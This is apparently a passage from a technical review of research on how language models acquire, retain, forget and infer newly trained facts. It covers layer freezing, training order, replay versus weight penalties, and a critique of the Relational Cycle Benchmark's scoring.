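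The two measures are also closely related by design. Relabelling changes the names of the answers but keeps the groups, so the probe and the fine-tuned model both have to sort subjects into the same groups from examples. A high correlation partly means that a large model can extend the grouping where a very simple learner can. The result is still informative because the model could have solved the task another way, by recalling that Munich is in Europe and then converting "Europe" into "crab". If models mainly did this, recall should have been the better predictor. It was not, which fits models' difficulty with combining two facts without writing out the intermediate step.

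*Physics of Language Models* (2023) comes closest to an intervention. It trained models from scratch on invented biographies, and they predicted the facts in these texts with over 99% accuracy. But after fine-tuning on questions and answers about half the people, they could answer almost none about the other half. Using more varied biographies in the original training data fixed much of this. Mehri and Schütze take this to show that fine-tuning can extract the knowledge that a model encodes linearly on the person's name. However, varied text also changes much else about training, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of linearity.

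The choice of relations limits how far the finding applies. Each relation needed at least five answers, and each answer at least five subjects. This excludes spouses and most family relations, so the result does not show whether a model could infer that John and Jane are siblings. The older facts also came from pretraining, where they may have appeared many times. After only a few exposures to a fact, a model may at first be able to state it but not use it, as was often the case with the new citizenships in Shi's experiments.

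### Where the model stores a new fact

Even a well-encoded fact is of no use for an inference unless other parts of the network can find it and process it. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, call these parts extractive structures. Suppose a model learns that John Doe lives in Tokyo and then has to complete "The people in the city John Doe is from speak". Feng and colleagues divide the work between three groups of components, each an attention head or feed-forward block at a particular layer and word position:

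- Informative components hold the new link from John Doe to Tokyo, as changes to their weights.
- Upstream components process the name and pass on a signal that activates this link.
- Downstream components turn Tokyo into Japanese, using knowledge from pretraining.

To find the informative components, they estimated how much copying each component's fine-tuned weights into the original model would raise the probability of the right answer. For the new link to Tokyo, the informative components were mostly feed-forward blocks in the early and middle layers, at the position of the name. The downstream components were in late layers, at the last word of the prompt.

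A new fact may instead be needed for the second step. Suppose the model learns that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo. To name the mayor of the city that contains the Senso-ji Temple, it must first recall that the temple is in Tokyo and then use the new fact. The informative components for this task were in the late layers.

Feng and colleagues tested this division by freezing some of OLMo-7B's 32 layers during fine-tuning. They used 20 invented people and measured where the model ranked the right answer among 20 options. A rank of 0 is the top, and random guessing would average 9.5.

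| Layers that training could not change | Stated city | Inferred language | Stated mayor | Inferred mayor from a landmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| All (no training) | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

The model recalled the stated facts perfectly whichever part of the network could change, but each inference required the new fact to be in a particular part. A recall test therefore can't show whether the fact is in the right place. No one knows during training which inferences will be needed later, so Feng and colleagues recommend editing facts at every layer. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* likewise describes two ways in which fine-tuned models retrieve a new fact, one at the entity's name and one at the final word before the answer. The model sometimes needs both, though either can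 be enough.

A model also cannot use a fact in another lookup if the fact becomes available only near the output. Shi inserted the representation of the correct intermediate entity into models that had not been fine-tuned. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, this restored much of the second step at layers 2 to 10 but failed at late layers.

The right layers are necessary but not sufficient, as Balesni and colleagues found with pairs of invented facts. In Feng and colleagues' tests, one of the two facts was real, so the model had already learned how to process it during pretraining. Their measure is also lenient, because ranking Japanese first among 20 languages is easier than producing it without a list to choose from.

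### Why the order of training matters

Feng and colleagues suggest that a model learns these structures when it is trained on a consequence of a fact it has already stored. If it has stored the fact that John Doe lives in Tokyo and is then trained on the fact that he speaks Japanese, training can reduce the error by linking the stored city to the language. If the language comes first, the model has no stored city and can only memorise the answer.

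One experiment tested this with a made-up rule. Each city was assigned a random animal, and two nonsense verbs linked people to their city and to its animal. If Tokyo's animal was the tiger, then "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". The models trained on both kinds of statement about 80 people, then only on the cities of 20 new people. They were then tested on the new people's animals.

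Models did much better on this test when they had learned the first 80 people's cities before their animals than when they had learned the animals first. Mixing the two kinds of statement also worked. The models learned the 80 people's facts successfully in all three orders, and their final knowledge of those facts looked the same. This result agrees with Xu and colleagues' proof for a small model.

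A second experiment tested whether the later training really contained a reusable rule. Feng and colleagues trained one copy of the model on the cities and then on the animals, and recorded the change in weights during the second stage. They added this change to another copy, which had learned different cities for the same people:

$$W_{\text{graft}} = W_{F'} + (W_{F,\,\text{Impl}} - W_F)$$

W_F is the first copy after learning the original cities, W_{F, Impl} is that copy after also learning the animals, and W_{F'} is the second copy, which learned different cities. When the change from W_F to W_{F, Impl} was added to W_{F'}, the animals that matched the new cities rose from an average rank of 9.13 to 1.13. If the change had contained only memorised pairs of people and animals, the new model would have given the original animals. The original animals also rose, to 3.30, so the model had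 learned partly by rote. When the added change came from a model that had learned the animals without the cities, the animals that matched the new cities had an average rank of 8.38.

Facts in a stream do not always have to come before their consequences. If a model learned during pretraining to infer a language from a city, it can do the same with a new person's city. Order matters most when the stream introduces a new kind of inference. Even then, order does not fully explain generalisation, because models trained on the animals first still generalised a little, by a mechanism that Feng and colleagues could not identify.

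These effects are also sensitive to the learning rate and the model. At a learning rate of 0.00001, OLMo still learned the stated facts but was much worse at the inferences than at 0.000003. Someone who chose the training settings by recall alone could therefore easily miss the ones that allow inference. In Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, the effects were weaker and the grafted weights carried over more of the memorised answers.

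### Giving a meaningless token a meaning

Wu and colleagues separate storing a fact from learning which question asks for it. They invent 100 facts for each of five relations, such as mother and author. In the first phase, a model memorises the facts with a meaningless token in place of the relation, as in "Gene Finley X Cody Ross". In the second phase, it trains on ordinary questions, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?", for 50 of each relation's 100 pairs. They then test it on the other 50.

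After 20 passes in the first phase, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 36% of ordinary questions correctly. Wu and colleagues report that one pass through the 50 pairs, using a single form of question, raised this accuracy to 76% on the held-out facts. When questions used the trained wording, the average probability of the right answer for those facts rose from 0.18 to 0.79. The probability of the same answer did not rise for unrelated questions, so the model had not simply learned to give the memorised name whenever a question mentioned the person.

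The model generalised better when it had memorised the facts more thoroughly. With 100 facts about authors, accuracy on reworded questions after the second phase rose from 35% with three passes in the first phase to 98% with ten. After 20 passes, a second phase with one fact and one form of question was enough to reach 76%. But the model could not generalise when the first phase left out the meaningless token and trained only on pairs of names. It seems to need a consistent marker for the relation, to which it can later attach a meaning.

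Mehri and Schütze object that this is closer to generalising over wording than over facts. The 50 "held-out" facts were missing only from the second phase. The model had already memorised every answer in the first, so the test measures whether it can recall those answers when the question takes a new form. By contrast, no training text states in any form that Munich's label is "crab".

Other work supports this interpretation. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer model on facts about 256 subjects, then fine-tuned it to answer in a new format about half of them. The model could then also answer in that format about the other half. They conclude that fine-tuning taught the model a new way to access facts it had already stored, rather than new facts. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*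 (2025) reaches a similar result in theory, where fine-tuning has to cover enough of the ways the original text expressed the relations but does not need to revisit every fact.

The objection is right about the main experiment, but another of Wu and colleagues' tests involved more than a change of wording. After a model had memorised 100 mother-and-child pairs, they trained it on claims that, in 50 of the pairs, one person was abusing the other. The model extended the claim to the other 50 pairs while still answering the ordinary questions correctly. "Is abusing" is not a paraphrase of "is the mother of", so the model had applied a new relation to pairs for which no text had stated it. The inference is false, and it resembles the false links between cities and programming languages that the same training process can produce. This test is also easier than the relabelling test, because the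 answer is still a name the model has memorised with that person.

Memorisation gave much weaker results when the question required more than a new relation between the same two names. The reversal curse eased only when the second phase included reversed examples for some of the pairs. Accuracy on the other pairs then reached 26%, compared with 100% when the fact was in the prompt. On questions that combined two facts, accuracy was 14% without the first phase and after 5, 10 or 15 passes of it. It rose to 36% at 20 passes, while the original model scored 95% with both facts in its prompt.

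## What happens to earlier facts as more facts arrive?

Most of the experiments so far tested a model soon after it learned a fact. In a stream, training continues on other facts, and each can change the model's answers about earlier ones.

### Twenty facts, one after another

O'Neill and colleagues tested this with invented facts, such as that the metal Zorvathine melts when it gets colder than −10 °C. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on one fact at a time. Each fact had its own LoRA update, or "write", which they merged into the weights before training on the next fact.

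As in their comparison of narrow and varied text, they trained the model either on one repeated statement of the fact or on 24 varied examples. The table shows the model's accuracy on each of their five types of question after a single write, under the stricter of two grading rules.

| Type | Example | Repeated statement | Varied examples | Fact in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | What is unusual about Zorvathine? | 97% | 88% | 99% |
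| Paraphrase | What happens to it below −10 °C? | 95% | 83% | 93% |
| Application | How could you liquefy a solid piece? | 52% | 73% | 91% |
| Composition | Could a Zorvathine vessel hold liquid nitrogen? | 40% | 60% | 83% |
| Counterfactual | Does cooling make it melt or freeze? | 23% | 45–50% | 75% |

Suppose the model answers the question about liquid nitrogen with "Zorvathine melts below −10 °C". Lenient grading accepts this reply because the stated fact entails the answer, but strict grading rejects it because the model never drew the conclusion. O'Neill and colleagues call the difference between lenient and strict accuracy the entailment gap. It is roughly the share of answers that state the fact without drawing the conclusion.

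The choice of grading can change which training method scores higher. After 96 steps of training on a fact, models trained on varied examples scored 10.1 points higher than those trained on repeated statements under strict grading, but 13.6 points lower under lenient grading.

After twenty writes, strict accuracy on the earlier facts, excluding counterfactual questions, was 1% with repeated statements and 46% with varied examples. The repeated statements had taught the facts well enough at first, since the model answered 65% of the questions correctly before any later writes. Overtraining does not explain the loss either, because retention was still 6% with only 24 steps per fact.

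A second set of invented facts gave similar results, with retention of 1% to 7% for facts taught by repeated statements and 31% to 49% for those taught by varied examples. Most of the loss came early, and retention of facts taught by repeated statements had fallen to 2% after five later writes. Facts that contradict common expectations survived slightly better than neutral ones, although O'Neill and colleagues had predicted they would fade fastest. When the team extended the stream to a hundred writes with varied examples, retention levelled off at 25% to 28%.

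Models also lose earlier facts when new ones arrive in larger batches. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes a way to update a model without changing the file its developers distribute. After four updates of 500 facts each, the model kept 31% of its recall of the first batch. Some of this loss may be specific to the method, which has limited space for changes.

### The later training does the damage

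Methods that leave a large entailment gap after one write also tend to retain less after twenty. Across 15 combinations of training text, objective and update method, the rank correlation between the gap and retention was −0.68, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. With the three relevant question types counted separately, it was −0.53. Facts the model can only recite may be more fragile, or narrow training may do more damage to earlier facts. These runs can't distinguish between the two explanations because the same method wrote both the earlier and the later facts.

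To separate the two explanations, O'Neill and colleagues stored 24 facts with each kind of text, then followed each with ten later writes of each kind. They scored only questions that the model had answered correctly after both kinds of initial training.

| How the earlier fact was written | Later facts from repeated statements | Later facts from varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
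| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Changing the later facts from repeated statements to varied examples raised retention of the earlier fact by an average of 37.6 points. Changing how the earlier fact was written had no clear effect (−2.4 points, 95% confidence interval −9.2 to 4.1), so the fragility explanation looks wrong. Varied examples help a model use a fact, but these results give no sign that they protect it from later training.

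It is less clear why repeated statements do so much damage. O'Neill and colleagues gave both kinds of training the same number of steps, but that does not guarantee updates of the same size. If repeated statements move the weights further, the forgetting could come from larger updates rather than from the narrowness of the text. The damage was also broad, since even with the fact in its prompt, the model scored 45.5 points lower after later writes from repeated statements than after later writes from varied ones. The model sometimes got stuck repeating itself, but excluding the affected questions barely changed the result.

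Another of their experiments suggests that narrow text is only part of the explanation. They trained on repeated statements with a penalty for changing the model's output probabilities during each write. Retention after twenty writes rose from 1% to 36%, and the loss of general ability shrank from 66 points to 5. The text was the same, so something about the updates must matter too. However, the penalty also lowered the accuracy of initial learning to 49%.

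### Forgotten, or out of reach?

To find out whether the forgotten facts were still in the weights, O'Neill and colleagues measured the probability of the original training sentence before the write, just after it, and at the end of the stream. The share of the gain that remains is

$$R = \frac{\log p_{\text{end}} - \log p_{\text{before}}}{\log p_{\text{after}} - \log p_{\text{before}}}$$

so R is 1 if the model keeps the whole gain and 0 if it loses all of it. Among facts that failed every question under strict grading, the median R was 69% for repeated statements and 79% for varied examples. Sentences that the model had never trained on also became more probable, because the other writes resembled them. After a correction for this, the figures were 57% and 67%.

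A high R shows that training left a lasting trace, but not that the model is close to being able to answer. In an invented example, a write raises a sentence's log-probability from −30 to −10, and the log-probability later falls to −16.2. R is then 0.69, but the sentence is about 500 times less probable than it was just after the write.

When the model was trained on repeated statements, 69% of its wrong answers about forgotten facts contained material from a fact learned later. It had apparently started to answer questions about one invented thing with facts about another. With varied examples, the figure was 1%, but this comparison is weak because there were only three facts on which the model failed every question.

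Even when no further facts were added, the model often failed to retrieve what it had learned. When O'Neill and colleagues asked it to state a fact that it could answer questions about, it succeeded 34% of the time. It correctly answered 32% of questions that needed two trained facts, compared with 91% when both facts were in the prompt. They describe the knowledge as tied to particular questions, with no general way for the model to look it up.

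In one small result, relearning a forgotten fact used up the whole training budget, while learning a completely new fact took eight steps. This does not fit very well with the idea of an intact but hidden memory, or with the rapid relearning that French's review describes. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that the model first had to undo the link between the old question and the newer answer. That is plausible, but they made very few such comparisons.

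### How new facts can hide old ones

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* gives stronger evidence that a fact can stay in a model's weights when the model fails to recall it. A transformer learned two groups of biographies, A and B, and then trained only on new people whose facts overlapped with group B. Its recall of group A fell sharply, partly recovered as it learned the new facts, and then declined slowly. Since group A never reappeared in training, the recovery must have come from knowledge still in the weights.

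A small network without attention reproduces this pattern. It represents the subject of fact i as

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

where μ is a direction that all subjects share, eᵢ is specific to one subject, and α sets how much they have in common. The answers in group A come from one half of the vocabulary. Those in group B and the new facts come from the other half. At first, the model's errors on the new facts all have something in common, because it gives too little probability to that second half. Since the subjects overlap, correcting these errors also moves the internal state h of every old fact:

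$$\frac{dh_{\text{old}}}{dt} \approx -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}_{\text{new}}$$

Here δ̄ is the average error signal from the new facts. All the old states move in the same direction, towards answers from the second half, so the model gets group A wrong. But the states keep their positions relative to one another, and for most facts in group A the model still ranks the right answer first among the answers from that group's half.

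Recovery depends on normalisation, a step in transformers that rescales each internal state to a fixed length. Because the length is fixed, a large shared shift shrinks the part of the state that identifies an individual fact. This does no harm while the new facts' individual parts still lead to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the new facts, those parts lead to right answers and the shift interferes with them, so training reverses the shift and the old facts become readable again. In versions of the network without normalisation, the old facts never recovered.

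A direct test also supports this explanation. Removing the part of the update that acts on the shared direction restored recall of group A almost completely in the small network, and removing a single direction from each update restored recall of old facts in a pretrained language model. Removing the direction helps less as training continues, because small changes specific to each fact accumulate and gradually weaken recall of that fact. Both kinds of forgetting therefore occur, and a single test score cannot distinguish them.

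A stream that trains on one fact at a time may be an extreme case of this. While the model trains on each fact, every example pushes it towards the same few answers, which could explain why O'Neill and colleagues' model gave answers from later facts. Neither team tested this connection.

### Recognition outlasts recall

Whether a fact counts as forgotten also depends on the form of the question. Models learn to recognise a new fact before they can produce it, and Davidson and colleagues found that models lose these abilities in the reverse order. After teaching their eight models the invented facts, they continued training on unrelated facts from T-REx, a collection of sentences matched to fact triples. The models' ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to tell true statements from false ones declined more gradually and levelled off higher, especially in larger models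 and those trained longer on the invented facts.

A single memory could explain this. A yes-or-no question already contains the answer, so the model only has to judge it and a weak trace may be enough, whereas an open question requires the model to favour the right name over every alternative. O'Neill and colleagues found that facts did not pass through a stage where the model could recite them but not use them. In their second set of facts, the entailment gap for surviving facts was only 0 to 2 points. The results add that a fading fact may skip this recite-only stage and still leave the model able to recognise it.

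The same difference appears in models whose training data is secret. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the correct final score 50% of the time, but it accepted the correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Models were also worse at rejecting a song that had held a given chart position in a neighbouring week than at rejecting another song from the top ten, which suggests that they confuse neighbouring versions of a changing fact. These results cannot show whether the models learned the facts poorly or learned them and then partly forgot them.

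### Protecting general ability is easier than protecting facts

Even when O'Neill and colleagues trained their model on varied examples, its average score on general benchmarks fell from 81.0% to 62.3% over twenty writes. They found a good remedy in context distillation, which trains a model without the fact in its prompt to match the output probabilities of a "teacher" whose prompt includes it. When the teacher was a frozen copy of the original model, the trained model lost no general ability over twenty writes and retained 54% of the earlier facts. When the teacher was the current model, with all its accumulated changes, general ability fell by 31 points and retention was 21%.

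The frozen teacher therefore nearly solves one problem but leaves almost half of the other. In the hundred-write stream, O'Neill and colleagues also trained all the facts so far into a fresh copy of the original model after every twenty writes. This restored much of the general ability, but final retention was 25%, compared with 28% without the retraining. They do not know why teaching the old facts again did not improve retention.

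A more targeted idea is to remove the part of each update that would harm earlier facts. They estimated the direction g in which a change to the weights would most increase the error on those facts, scaled to length 1, and replaced each update Δθ with

$$\Delta\theta_{\perp} = \Delta\theta - \max(0,\; g^{\top}\Delta\theta)\,g$$

This makes the update orthogonal (at right angles) to g whenever the update would have done harm. Retention improved by 1.4 points, but removing a random direction instead improved it by 1.8 points. The method's predictions of immediate harm had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual effects, but they did not predict forgetting over the whole stream. O-LoRA, an existing method that keeps each new LoRA update orthogonal to the earlier ones, did not solve the problem either.

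These failures do not rule out all methods of this kind. The test of the first method used only five stored facts, and *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* restored old facts by removing a different direction, the one the subjects shared.

### Are new facts safer in the prompt?

O'Neill and colleagues drew more cautious conclusions when they revised their paper. The first version, *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (July 2026), concludes that when facts have to survive later writes or combine with one another, "the reliable channel is context rather than the weights". The October revision, which has a slightly different title, says that forgetting "may be" a loss of access and lists the damage to general ability among its limitations.

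The first version's advice is reasonable for anyone using these methods. After twenty writes with varied examples, the model could still answer 77% of application and composition questions about the earlier facts when the prompt stated them. This doesn't show what remained in the weights, because a model that had never learned a fact could also read it in the prompt. Later training can make the model worse at using facts in the prompt. With new facts in the prompt, accuracy fell from 83% to 74% over the same twenty writes. It fell to 8% when the writes used repeated statements instead.

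The revision's more cautious claim fits the evidence better than the first version's, which is too strong as a general claim about weights. The retention experiments used one 4-billion-weight model and short streams of invented facts, and models clearly retain a great deal from pretraining.

### Why replay works where a penalty fails

Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, analyse a transformer with one layer to explain why some remedies last. In their model, each word of a person's name and of the surrounding sentence adds to the score of a possible answer o:

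$$\text{score}(o) = \sum_s a_s\, y_{o,s}$$

Here aₛ is the attention given to word s, and y is a table of how strongly each word supports each answer. Training moves this table towards values set by how often words and answers occur together in the current data. If the old facts are absent from that data, those values don't depend on them, and the influence of the table's initial values shrinks with every update. The theory therefore predicts that the model will eventually forget the old facts completely.

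Regularisation adds a penalty for moving weights away from their old values. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a well-known version, makes the penalty larger for weights that mattered more to earlier learning. Wang and colleagues conclude that such penalties slow forgetting without changing where it ends. *A simplified version with a single weight* shows what this depends on. If the new data pull the weight towards y_new with strength h, and a penalty of strength k and importance w pulls it back towards y_old, it settles at

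$$y = \frac{h\,y_{\text{new}} + k w\,y_{\text{old}}}{h + k w}$$

When w is close to zero, the end point is approximately y_new, whatever the weight's starting value. When w is large, part of the old value survives, so a penalty can in principle change the end point. Wang and colleagues argue that a word would keep its old associations only if all its entries in the table had substantial importance, which they do not expect in a real model.

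Instance replay instead changes y_new itself. If a share α of the training data is new and the rest is old, the answers associated with each word become a mixture of α parts new and 1 − α parts old. The model therefore keeps learning the old associations, and the rest of a person's name can help it choose between the answers.

To test the theory, Wang and colleagues trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people and then on biographies of 20,000 new ones. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-0.5B got the first token of an answer right. In the rows with replay, 90% of the training data was new.

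| Method | Old people | New people |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 25.2% | 95.4% |
| EWC, strongest penalty | 13.2% | 95.2% |
| Replay of one biography for every old person | 94.2% | 95.5% |
| Replay of two biographies for half of the old people | 82.8% | 95.6% |

Weaker EWC penalties did not help either, and they made the model worse at giving complete answers about the new people. This is strong evidence against EWC in this setting, but not against every penalty. O'Neill and colleagues' penalty, which acted on the model's outputs instead of its weights, preserved many more facts over a short stream.

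In the last row of the table, even if the model got every answer right for the half of the old people it saw again, it must have been right at least about 65% of the time for the other half, far above the 25% without replay. Replay therefore seems to protect facts that it never repeats, as one would expect if part of the forgetting is a shared loss of access. The one-layer theory is too simple to settle this, because it has no normalisation step and so cannot produce the recovery without replay that *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* describes.

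Replay needs old data, which a strict stream does not keep. Wang and colleagues' alternative, STOC, has the original model generate the replay text. It prompts the model with the fragments of new text that receive the most attention, since these are likely to bring up related facts. With this generated text, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 64.7% on facts about the earlier people, compared with 62.6% for LAMOL, an earlier method that prompts the model with special tokens. In a test with facts from a real question-answering dataset, STOC raised the same model's score on its existing knowledge only from 34.6% to 37.5%.

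Generated replay can also protect only what the model can write down. That may be enough for knowledge from pretraining, but O'Neill and colleagues' model could state newly trained facts on request only about a third of the time, so many recent facts might never appear in the replay text.

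## How does the Relational Cycle Benchmark separate stored facts from inferable ones?

Rahmati and colleagues built the Relational Cycle Benchmark to measure both forgetting and inference in a single training run. The model trains on a stream of facts that implies other relations without stating them. The benchmark then scores the stated facts, to measure forgetting, separately from the unstated relations, to measure inference.

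### From a pattern to a paragraph

The benchmark starts from 51 relation patterns, which are small graphs with placeholders for names. One has the links "A is the mother of B", "A is the mother of C" and "B is a sibling of C". Every pattern has at least three relations and contains a cycle, a path of links that leads back to its start if their direction is ignored. If the experimenters remove one link from a cycle, the others still connect the two entities it joined, so the remaining text may contain enough information to recover the missing link.

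Rahmati and colleagues filled each pattern with about 25 sets of real entities from Wikidata, a public database of facts, which gave 1,245 instances. In each instance they held out one relation (the unknown edge) and wrote the others (the known edges) as a short paragraph. Some known edges are distractors, which are irrelevant to the missing relation. The wording varies, so a paragraph may contain "Sarah is John's mother" or "John's mother is Sarah", and facts about the same subject may share a sentence. The model trains only on these paragraphs.

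One paragraph contains these four facts:

- Ljubljana is in Slovenia.
- The Academy of Theatre, Radio, Film and Television is in Ljubljana.
- Polde Bibič works for the University of Ljubljana.
- Polde Bibič studied at the Academy.

The known edges lead from the University of Ljubljana to Bibič, then to the Academy, to Ljubljana and to Slovenia. The unknown edge completes the cycle by linking the university to Slovenia, the country where it is based.

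The four facts do not entail "Slovenia", the answer almost anyone would give, because people can study in one country and work in another. This is easier to see with letters in place of the names: P is in Q, R is in P, and S studied at R and works for T. T is probably in Q, since many people work in the country where they trained, but that is a statistical generalisation. With the real names, a model can skip the chain and take the answer from "Ljubljana" in the university's name.

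In another instance, the paragraph describes *Closing time* as a dance film with Mette Ingvartsen in the cast, and the unknown edge is that Ingvartsen works in dance. This inference is also likely but not certain, because a dance film can include ordinary actors.

Rahmati and colleagues used a set of rules to decide which unknown edges are derivable, meaning that the known edges entail them. Only 680 of the 1,245 unknown edges (54.6%) are derivable. If a pattern had no entailment under the rules, they picked its held-out relation at random.

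| Domain | Instances (one unknown edge each) | Derivable unknown edges | Known edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genealogy | 500 | 200 (40%) | 700 |
| Profession | 180 | 180 (100%) | 900 |
| Arts | 115 | 50 (43%) | 280 |
| Science | 100 | 25 (25%) | 125 |
| History | 100 | 100 (100%) | 200 |
| Music | 100 | 25 (25%) | 125 |
| Geopolitics | 75 | 25 (33%) | 175 |
| Sports | 75 | 75 (100%) | 225 |
| Total | 1,245 | 680 (54.6%) | 2,730 |

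Family relations make up 40% of the instances and more than half of the underivable edges (300 of 565), so they strongly influence the overall score.

The genealogy row of the table implies that some facts appear in more than one paragraph. Each cycle has at least three relations, so holding one out leaves at least two known edges. The 500 instances must therefore contain at least 1,000 statements of known edges, but the table, which counts each distinct edge once, lists only 700. The repeated facts get extra exposures during training. One paragraph might also state a relation that another holds out, and searching the training text for every unknown edge would show whether this happens.

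The edges in the table add up to 3,975, but Rahmati and colleagues elsewhere give a total of 3,295 unique triples. The difference is 680, so the smaller figure probably leaves out the derivable edges.

### Scoring a stream

To test a triple, the experimenters give the model the subject and the relation, and measure the probability it assigns to the object. The answer counts as correct if this probability is above a threshold, τ. They test the model at regular intervals during training. Let Bᵢ be the set of items that have arrived since the previous test, Hᵢ the set of all earlier items, and cᵢ(d) a number that is 1 if the model gets item d right at test i and 0 if it does not. The three measures are then

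$$\text{online accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{d \in B_i} c_i(d)}{|B_i|}, \qquad \text{cumulative accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{d \in B_i \cup H_i} c_i(d)}{|B_i \cup H_i|}$$

$$\text{forgetting} = \frac{|\{d \in H_i : c_i(d) = 0 \text{ and } c_t(d) = 1 \text{ for some } t < i\}|}{|\{d \in H_i : c_t(d) = 1 \text{ for some } t < i\}|}$$

Online accuracy covers only the newest items, while cumulative accuracy covers all items so far. Forgetting counts only earlier items that the model once got right and now gets wrong.

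*The following results are invented.* Four facts arrive one at a time, with a test after each.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact 1 | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Fact 2 | | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Fact 3 | | | Right | Right |
| Fact 4 | | | | Wrong |
| Online accuracy | 1/1 | 0/1 | 1/1 | 0/1 |
| Cumulative accuracy | 1/1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| Forgetting | | 0/1 | 1/1 | 1/3 |

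Online accuracy averages 50% over the four tests, and cumulative accuracy ends at 50%. The model learned fact 2 only after fact 3 arrived, which raises cumulative accuracy but not online accuracy. Fact 4 does not count as forgotten, because the model never got it right.

Forgetting falls from 100% at test 3 to 33% at test 4, although the model still gets fact 1 wrong. It falls only because the group of facts the model has answered correctly at least once has grown. This group is small early in a stream, so a few losses can produce a large spike in forgetting.

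Rahmati and colleagues calculate each measure separately for known and unknown edges. Known edges make up 69% of the total, so a model could get a good combined score with little ability to infer anything. For unknown edges, "forgetting" means losing an answer that the model inferred, guessed or knew beforehand, because no training text stated these relations.

### Stories that share a proverb

The patterns in the Relational Cycle Benchmark are explicit and repetitive. To test a looser kind of shared structure, Rahmati and colleagues built the Narrative Abstraction Benchmark from ePiC, a collection of 250 proverbs with ten stories for each. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 15 more stories per proverb, on different subjects but with the same underlying meaning. Of the roughly 6,250 stories, 90% are for training and 10% for testing.

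Each story has two endings: the correct one is its original last sentence, and the distractor is a sentence by the same Qwen model that follows naturally from the story but does not fit the proverb. In a story for "procrastination is the thief of time", a son puts off a 20-minute oil change and six months later is stuck at the roadside with a ruined engine. In the correct ending, he loses more than 29 hours to waiting and extra travel. In the distractor, he gets the engine fixed quickly. The model being tested is right if it assigns a higher probability to the correct ending, so guessing would score 50%.

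The two benchmarks use "known" and "unknown" differently. An unknown edge is a missing relation between entities that appeared in training. An unknown story has new people and events and shares only its meaning with the training stories.

Before any training on the benchmark, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights all scored between 51% and 54%, so earlier knowledge gave them almost no advantage. But a Qwen model wrote all the distractors, which may have lowered these scores, because Qwen models may assign especially high probability to its sentences. Many of the correct endings come from ePiC, so training could raise the score by teaching a model the style of those endings. An experimenter could check for this by comparing the two endings without the story.

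Some distractors are also weak, although Rahmati and colleagues checked them by hand. In a story for "laughter is the best medicine", someone reads a funny speech to a sick grandfather. The mood improves in both endings, with the family laughing in the correct one and the grandfather's eyes lighting up with curiosity in the distractor. Preferring the distractor therefore would not show that a model had missed the point of the story.

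### What can a right answer mean?

Deduction alone can correctly answer 54.6% of the unknown edges in the Relational Cycle Benchmark. A model can get the rest right only through prior knowledge, by relying on what is usually true, or by guessing. A single score for all unknown edges therefore mixes deduction with statistical generalisation.

Reporting accuracy separately for derivable and underivable edges would help distinguish stored facts from inferable ones. If training raised accuracy on unknown edges by 6 points, that would be about 75 more correct edges.

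| Where the 75 new right answers are | Gain on derivable edges | Gain on underivable edges | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All derivable | 11 points | 0 points | The model draws entailed conclusions |
| Spread evenly | 6 points | 6 points | Training helps in some general way, such as practice with the wording |
| All underivable | 0 points | 13 points | The model learns what is usually true |

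The split would be inconclusive because a derivable answer can also be the most common one. A reference result for each group, with the fact given in the prompt, would also help.

A more serious problem is that the answer is always in the training paragraph. Both ends of the missing link belong to a cycle, so each also appears in a known link. For example, Slovenia is the only country in the paragraph about Bibič, so a model could give the right answer by loosely associating all the names in the paragraph and picking the one that is a country. Balesni and colleagues had the same doubt about their two-hop results when both facts were in one document. Rahmati and colleagues' shuffled control does not remove this doubt, because they shuffled only the copies with masked names, not the original paragraphs.

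Putting the premises in one paragraph also makes the test easier than learning from a real stream, where the fact about Jane's mother might arrive long after the fact about John's. An experimenter could test that case by splitting each paragraph and placing its facts at different points in the stream.

The entities are real, so old knowledge can inflate the scores, as the results of the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model before training suggest. The table adds two larger models from the same family, also before any training on the benchmark:

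| Model size | Unknown edges | Known edges |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 34.7% | 47.0% |
| 3 billion weights | 30.2% | 45.4% |
| 7 billion weights | 43.6% | 60.6% |

The untrained 7-billion-weight model scored higher on unknown edges than the 1.5-billion-weight model did after training with masked copies (40.9%). So a high score can come from a larger store of old facts as easily as from better inference. Old knowledge also affects the forgetting score, because losing a fact from the original training during the stream counts the same as losing a newly learned one. Testing every edge before training, and reporting results only for the edges the model got wrong, would remove most of this problem.

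All these scores depend on τ, which Rahmati and colleagues describe only as a predefined threshold. The choice of τ can change which model looks better. Suppose one model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to the right answers to four questions, while another assigns 0.4 to each. The first scores 50% whether τ is 0.5 or 0.3, but the second scores 0% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.3. A threshold also penalises relations with several correct answers. If John has three siblings and the model divides its probability evenly between them, none can have a probability above a third.

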